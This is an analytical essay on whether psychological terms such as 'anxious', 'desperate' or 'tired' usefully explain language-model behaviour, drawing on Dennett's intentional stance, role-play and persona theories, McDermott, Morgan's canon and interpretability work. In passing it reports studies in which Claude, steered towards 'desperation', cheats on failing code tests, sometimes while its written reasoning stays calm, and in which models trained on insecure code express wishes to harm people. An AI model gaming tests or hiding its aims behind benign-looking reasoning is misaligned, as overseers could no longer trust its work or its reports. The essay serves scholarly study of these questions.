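The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed in 1971 that mental terms need no justification beyond the predictions they make possible. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of nature to its physical state. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its makers designed it to do. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, repeats Dennett's example of a chess program that "wants" to protect its queen. An opponent can predict the program's next move this way without reading its code or deciding whether it really wants anything.

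The stance works well for the "context anxiety" of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose the model believes it has 50,000 tokens left and wants to deliver something before they run out. A rational agent would then wrap up, and would stop hurrying if the announced budget rose to a million. Cognition saw this behavior when it changed the announced budget.

Psychological explanation fails for the small models that did worse at sums after thousands of blank spaces, because no combination of beliefs and wishes makes that rational. This fits Dennett's view, as described in *Intentional systems* (2023), a commentary on his article, that people mostly adopt the physical stance when a thing isn't working as it should, as when a wet match won't light.

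This limits how well the stance can justify words like "tired". A tired accountant makes mistakes that don't follow from anything the accountant believes or wants. So the stance strictly supports "the model acts as if it believed its context was nearly full" but not "the model is tired". We can still judge "tired" by its predictions, and its prediction for idle filler was wrong.

### Characters learned from human text

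A more specific reason to expect human psychology to work on language models is that they learned from human writing. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests describing a chatbot as playing a character. We can then say that the character is frightened without saying that the model is. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) describes this as a way to use anthropomorphic language "with a degree of impunity".

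The initial description of the character is necessarily brief, and the conversation adds to it or overwrites it, so the role changes during the session. This fits the conversation in which Qwen took on the role of an insider-trading broker as the user asked about the broker's background.

The role-play view also leads to tests. Suppose a model trained before the 2022 World Cup names France as the world champions. If it is playing an honest character with outdated information, it should give much the same answer every time someone regenerates the reply. If it is making things up, the answers should vary widely. A deceptive character might be consistent too, but its story should change with what the listener already knows.

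Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models and weren't sure that the metaphor survives post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from Anthropic, argue that it largely does:

1. To predict human text, a model has to learn how many kinds of people and characters behave.
2. Post-training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.
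3. The model fills in the Assistant's behaviour from what it has learned about people.
4. So human psychology predicts much of what the Assistant does, even if it is a poor guide to the model that writes the Assistant.

The best evidence for psychological explanation concerns training. Models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests may express a wish to harm people, although the training examples contained no such wish. This doesn't happen if the same examples include a request for insecure code. The difference makes sense if training teaches the model what sort of character would write the answer, since someone who secretly plants security flaws is probably malicious and someone who writes them on request is not.

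Gemma's despair only partly supports the argument. Human psychology predicts frustration after repeated rejection, but not such large differences between models from different developers. Marks and colleagues could say that Gemma's post-training selected a more fragile character. That is plausible, but they would be explaining the result after seeing it.

Mistakes that people wouldn't make are a bigger problem for psychological explanation. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then said it was correct and apologised for the confusion. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to limited ability or "bugs" in how the model portrays the Assistant. They compare the model to an author who wrongly thinks that water boils at 50°C and has a character repeat it.

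This is reasonable for arithmetic, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts in its favour and behaviour that isn't human-like can count as a bug. Rodionov and colleagues' models checked their answers less after a passage of Shakespeare. This could be because the character was losing patience or because the model was portraying it badly. The premises allow both explanations, so they don't predict whether a change of character would restore the checking.

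Marks and colleagues also leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless dice problem and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model completed the message with the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. The Assistant's preferences seem to have affected the completion even though the model was writing the user's words.

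### Names that promise too much

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped those parts had. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott advised calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it understands something. Naming a program after an ability doesn't give it that ability, so if a claim is convincing only under the suggestive name, the name is its only support.

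Another of his examples, quoted in the essay *Truly Part of You*, is a program that stores the statement that happiness is a state of mind. If we rename "state of mind" as "G1073", the program contains only the information that happiness is a G1073, which is much less impressive.

Mitchell also applies the criticism to the names of tests. After models beat people on a set of questions with "reading comprehension" in its name, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Models can score well on many such tests by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, without having the general skill the test is named after.

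The Fatigue Index is much less interesting if we give it a neutral name such as G0034. "G0034 is high when a small model repeats itself" is a useful finding, but nobody would conclude from it that the model needs a rest, or that G0034 should rise in the third hour of a coding job.

The "desperate" vector is easier to defend. If we call it vector 43, it still becomes active when Claude's code fails its tests, and adding it still makes Claude cheat more often. But we can no longer assume from the name that it resembles human desperation in other ways, for example that reassurance would calm it. McDermott said that researchers who use such names are begging the question "until proven innocent", so evidence can justify a name.

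### Morgan's canon and the opposite bias

In 1894, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan gave animal psychologists a stricter rule, that they should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Morgan's dog could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had watched it learn this by accident and repetition, but a visitor might have thought that the dog understood latches.

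The rule leads to a sensible conclusion about the models Sinha and colleagues tested, which made more mistakes when the context already contained mistakes. We know that models continue patterns in their context, and that is enough to explain the errors. We therefore don't need to attribute them to discouragement, as we might if a person made them.

In other cases it is unclear which explanation is the "lower" one. Morgan could appeal to a scale of faculties from simple animals to humans. In a language model, copying a wrong sum and representing a character's frustration both depend on the same kinds of computation, and the model learned both from text. The best substitute for the scale is probably to prefer the explanation with fewer unsupported assumptions, which can change as evidence comes in. For example, explaining Claude's cheating by a representation of desperation required a much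 larger assumption before emotion vectors were found in Claude. Morgan later added a similar qualification, accepting a higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the faculty.

The primatologist Frans de Waal replied to strict followers of the canon that refusing to see human-like traits in animals is also a bias, which he called "anthropodenial". He argued that if a chimpanzee and a human behave alike after a fight, their common ancestry makes similar causes likely, and that assuming different causes is the more complicated explanation.

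This reply applies less well to models, because they share no ancestor with us and training rewards them directly for producing text like ours. Human-like text from a model is therefore weaker evidence of human-like causes than human-like behaviour in a chimpanzee. The resemblance is still a reason to look for such causes, and someone who rules them out beforehand may not look for them.

Sofroniew and colleagues make this case for Claude. They accept that attributing emotions to models can lead to misplaced trust and over-attachment, but argue that people who refuse all such reasoning may miss important behaviour or fail to understand it. For example, calling Gemini's collapse over the compiler a looping bug drew attention away from the self-criticism that came before the loop.

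They even call anthropomorphic reasoning "essential" for understanding these models, which is too strong. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found their "task badness" direction using stories that contained no emotional words, although emotional vocabulary then helped describe it.

### Reading a model's text as its thoughts

Freire and colleagues list 21 concerns about describing AI in human terms, from misplaced trust to confusion over who is responsible for harm. Much of their argument concerns how fluent text gives readers the impression of a mind, even when there is little other evidence for one, because language ordinarily comes from people with beliefs and feelings. They call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They don't rule out artificial minds, and they accept mental terms as shorthand as long as the speaker makes the scope clear.

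The danger may depend on which psychological word is used. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who attributed more knowledge and reasoning to ChatGPT were more likely to take its advice, while those who attributed more emotion to it were slightly less likely to. These are only correlations, but they suggest that "the model knows" carries a greater risk of misplaced trust than "the model is anxious". Words for feelings carry a different risk, that people will become attached to something that may not feel anything.

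Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to treating the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer as a record of its thinking. Training normally rewards the model for its final answer, whether or not the text before it is correct. The text can therefore help the model reach an answer without describing how it got there.

In the main experiment, researchers trained small models to find paths through mazes, using examples that included the steps a standard search program had taken through each maze. They trained other models on examples in which the steps were swapped, so that each maze came with the steps for a different one. These models found paths about as well, and sometimes better. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped steps, perhaps because the models then had no consistent pattern to learn.

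The length of a model's intermediate text was also misleading. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long text for a trivial problem with no walls between start and goal, in many cases until its context was full. In another study, people who saw a model's intermediate text or a summary of it accepted wrong answers more often than people who saw only the answer.

The developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 highlighted the word "aha" in its text as a sign of insight. Kambhampati and colleagues reply, less convincingly, that a model has no internal state that the word could express, because each step differs from the last only by one more token. But a model's internal activity does change from token to token, and emotion vectors can switch on and off within a sentence. A better objection is that nobody has shown that "aha" coincides with any particular change inside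 the model.

The maze models are also very different from an assistant. They show that intermediate text can help without being meaningful, but not that an assistant's reasoning is meaningless. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some of that reasoning may be interpretable, but think users can't rely on this.

Their warning matters for several of the cases. In the Tower of Hanoi study, Igbinedion and colleagues detected "anxiety" by having judges read the models' reasoning. Dhoot and Shah suspected that Gemma 4's apologies were only politeness because its reasoning stayed dry, which assumes that the model is more candid in its reasoning than in its reply. The clearest support for the warning is that Claude, when steered towards "desperate", sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm.

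### Friedman and Duede: start from behaviour

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that looking inside a model, an alternative to relying on its text, doesn't settle which mental state it has either. The paper describes a common procedure in which researchers list the features that a state such as belief should have, search for an internal representation with those features, and conclude that the model has the state if they find one. For belief, the list might require that the representation is usually accurate, fits with the model's other representations, works across topics and guides what the model does.

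To test whether a language model represents truth, researchers often use a probe, a small program that learns to classify the model's internal activity. They might train one on the activity produced by "China is bigger than the Vatican", labeled "true", and by "Russia is smaller than Hungary", labeled "false". If the probe then labels new sentences correctly, they infer that the model represents truth. One early probe failed on sentences containing negations. Later ones do better, but Friedman and Duede point out that a probe could be detecting what experts widely believe, which would give nearly the same labels.

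Even a perfect truth probe might not detect belief. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent without believing it. Belief and acceptance both guide action and have to be fairly consistent, so we have to change the situation to tell them apart. The lawyer's belief should respond to new evidence and stay the same outside the courtroom, whereas the acceptance depends on what is at stake. Training a probe on labelled sentences doesn't involve this comparison.

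They raise a similar problem for intentions. The same measurement can count for or against an intention, depending on what we think intentions are like. When Claude writes a couplet and has settled on "hat" as the last word, the alternative "cat" can still influence how it writes the line. This influence looks like evidence against an intention, because intending something involves committing to it, but people who commit to a plan often keep a backup that affects how they carry out the original. Friedman and Duede therefore consider the matching of internal features to everyday mental categories too fragile.

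Their alternative borrows from neuroscience. Some fish find objects in the dark by producing a weak electric field. Researchers had mapped how these fish respond to electrical signals applied across the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly come from other fish, while signals from prey cover a much smaller area of the body. This led them to apply signals to small areas, and they found a filtering mechanism in the nervous system that they would otherwise have missed.

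Friedman and Duede propose that researchers start with what a language model does in conversation and vary its training and system prompt, the user's messages, the available tools and the contents of the context. They want severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. One of their examples is a study by Geng and colleagues, which asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated the question or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. We can use this finding without deciding whether the models believed anything.

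Some of the best experiments on changes during a session already work this way. Soligo and colleagues, for example, gave Gemma neutral replies instead of rejections. This was a severe test of the claim that rejection matters, because Gemma would still have produced despairing replies if the length of the conversation or failure alone had been enough.

They were not a severe test of the word "despair", though, because behaviour can fit several mental categories, just as internal features can. More varied conditions reduce the number of categories that fit, but Friedman and Duede's own approach still has, to a lesser degree, the problem they find in probes.

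The strongest reply to them comes from steering, which they don't discuss in connection with emotions. A probe only reads a model's activity, whereas steering changes it, so researchers can measure how the model then behaves. The experiments by Sofroniew and colleagues therefore show that the representations affect what Claude does, which someone who studied only its text could have missed.

However, steering doesn't establish that the label is right, as the comparison of rival directions in Qwen showed. To choose between the labels, researchers have to steer in many situations where desperation, difficulty and failure alone would lead to different actions. This is largely the method Friedman and Duede recommend, with an internal intervention added to what researchers vary. They accept that work on mechanisms can produce important results and deny only that it is the largest part of the explanation.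 I would give mechanisms a larger share than they do in explaining why a calm-sounding model cheats.

### Four uses of one word

People on both sides of these arguments often mean different things by the same psychological word, such as "anxious" in "the model is anxious about its context".

| Use of the word | What the sentence then means | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Label for a pattern | The model often stops early when the text mentions a limit | Counts over many runs |
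| Source of hypotheses | The model may be reacting to an expected limit, so try changing the announced one | The result of that experiment |
| Description of the character being written | The model is writing an assistant that worries about space | The wording of its replies |
| Claim about an inner state | Something inside the model works as anxiety does and makes it stop early | Internal measurements and steering, compared with rival labels |

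Even a successful claim about an inner state would leave open whether the model feels anything.

An argument can switch between these uses unnoticed. For example, a developer might write that an agent showed context anxiety in 30 of 100 runs, that anxiety impairs performance, and that the agent therefore needs reassurance. In the first claim, "anxiety" is a label for stopping early, but in the second it means a state that people have. The conclusion follows only if the agent has something like that state and the state makes it stop. If the agent stops because its training rewarded short answers, reassurance may do nothing.

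Igbinedion and colleagues come close to this. Their judges rated complaints in the text, and those ratings describe the character the model was writing. In their regression, they then treated the rating as something that lowers accuracy, which requires a cause inside the model.

People also make the reverse move, defending a strong claim by retreating to a weak one. For example, anyone who defends "cognitive fatigue" as only an analogy has to stop expecting rest to help.

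Critics can make the opposite mistake of assuming that if Gemini does not suffer, psychological words cannot help explain its behavior. Gemini could still have been writing a despairing character, and thinking about despair could suggest a useful experiment.

### Mechanical words can be empty too

"Attention" is a psychological word that engineers borrowed for a weighted average. When someone writes that a model stopped attending to its system prompt, they may mean that the prompt's measured share of the attention weights fell. Or they may mean only that the model stopped following the prompt, which describes the change without explaining it.

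"Dilution" has an exact meaning, so it can turn out to be wrong. Its simplest form failed when new instructions restored accuracy late in Canaverde and colleagues' conversations. Someone who still calls every lapse "dilution" after that result is only restating what we already knew, that an instruction has less influence than before.

"Bug" often explains the least, because it means only that a program does something its makers didn't intend. Kilpatrick's "looping bug" at least predicted repetition. In the persona selection model, a "bug" is whatever keeps the language model from portraying its character properly, so the word doesn't identify which part went wrong. By contrast, Yona and colleagues' account of the failure on repeated words identifies the faulty part and predicts which inputs will trigger the fault.

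Kambhampati and colleagues, who are so strict about "thinking", offer a replacement with the same weakness. They suggest that a reasoning model's intermediate text is a learned "prompt augmentation", an addition *PA* to the task *T* for which

P(solving *T* given *T* + *PA*) > P(solving *T* given *T*).

This restates the fact that needed explaining, which is that the added text makes a correct answer more likely. They call the idea speculative. It would become an explanation if someone used it to predict which additions help.

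The dilution formula did better in Xiang's work on fading prompts because it specified how much extra weight a prompt would need, which led to an experiment that could have proved the formula wrong.
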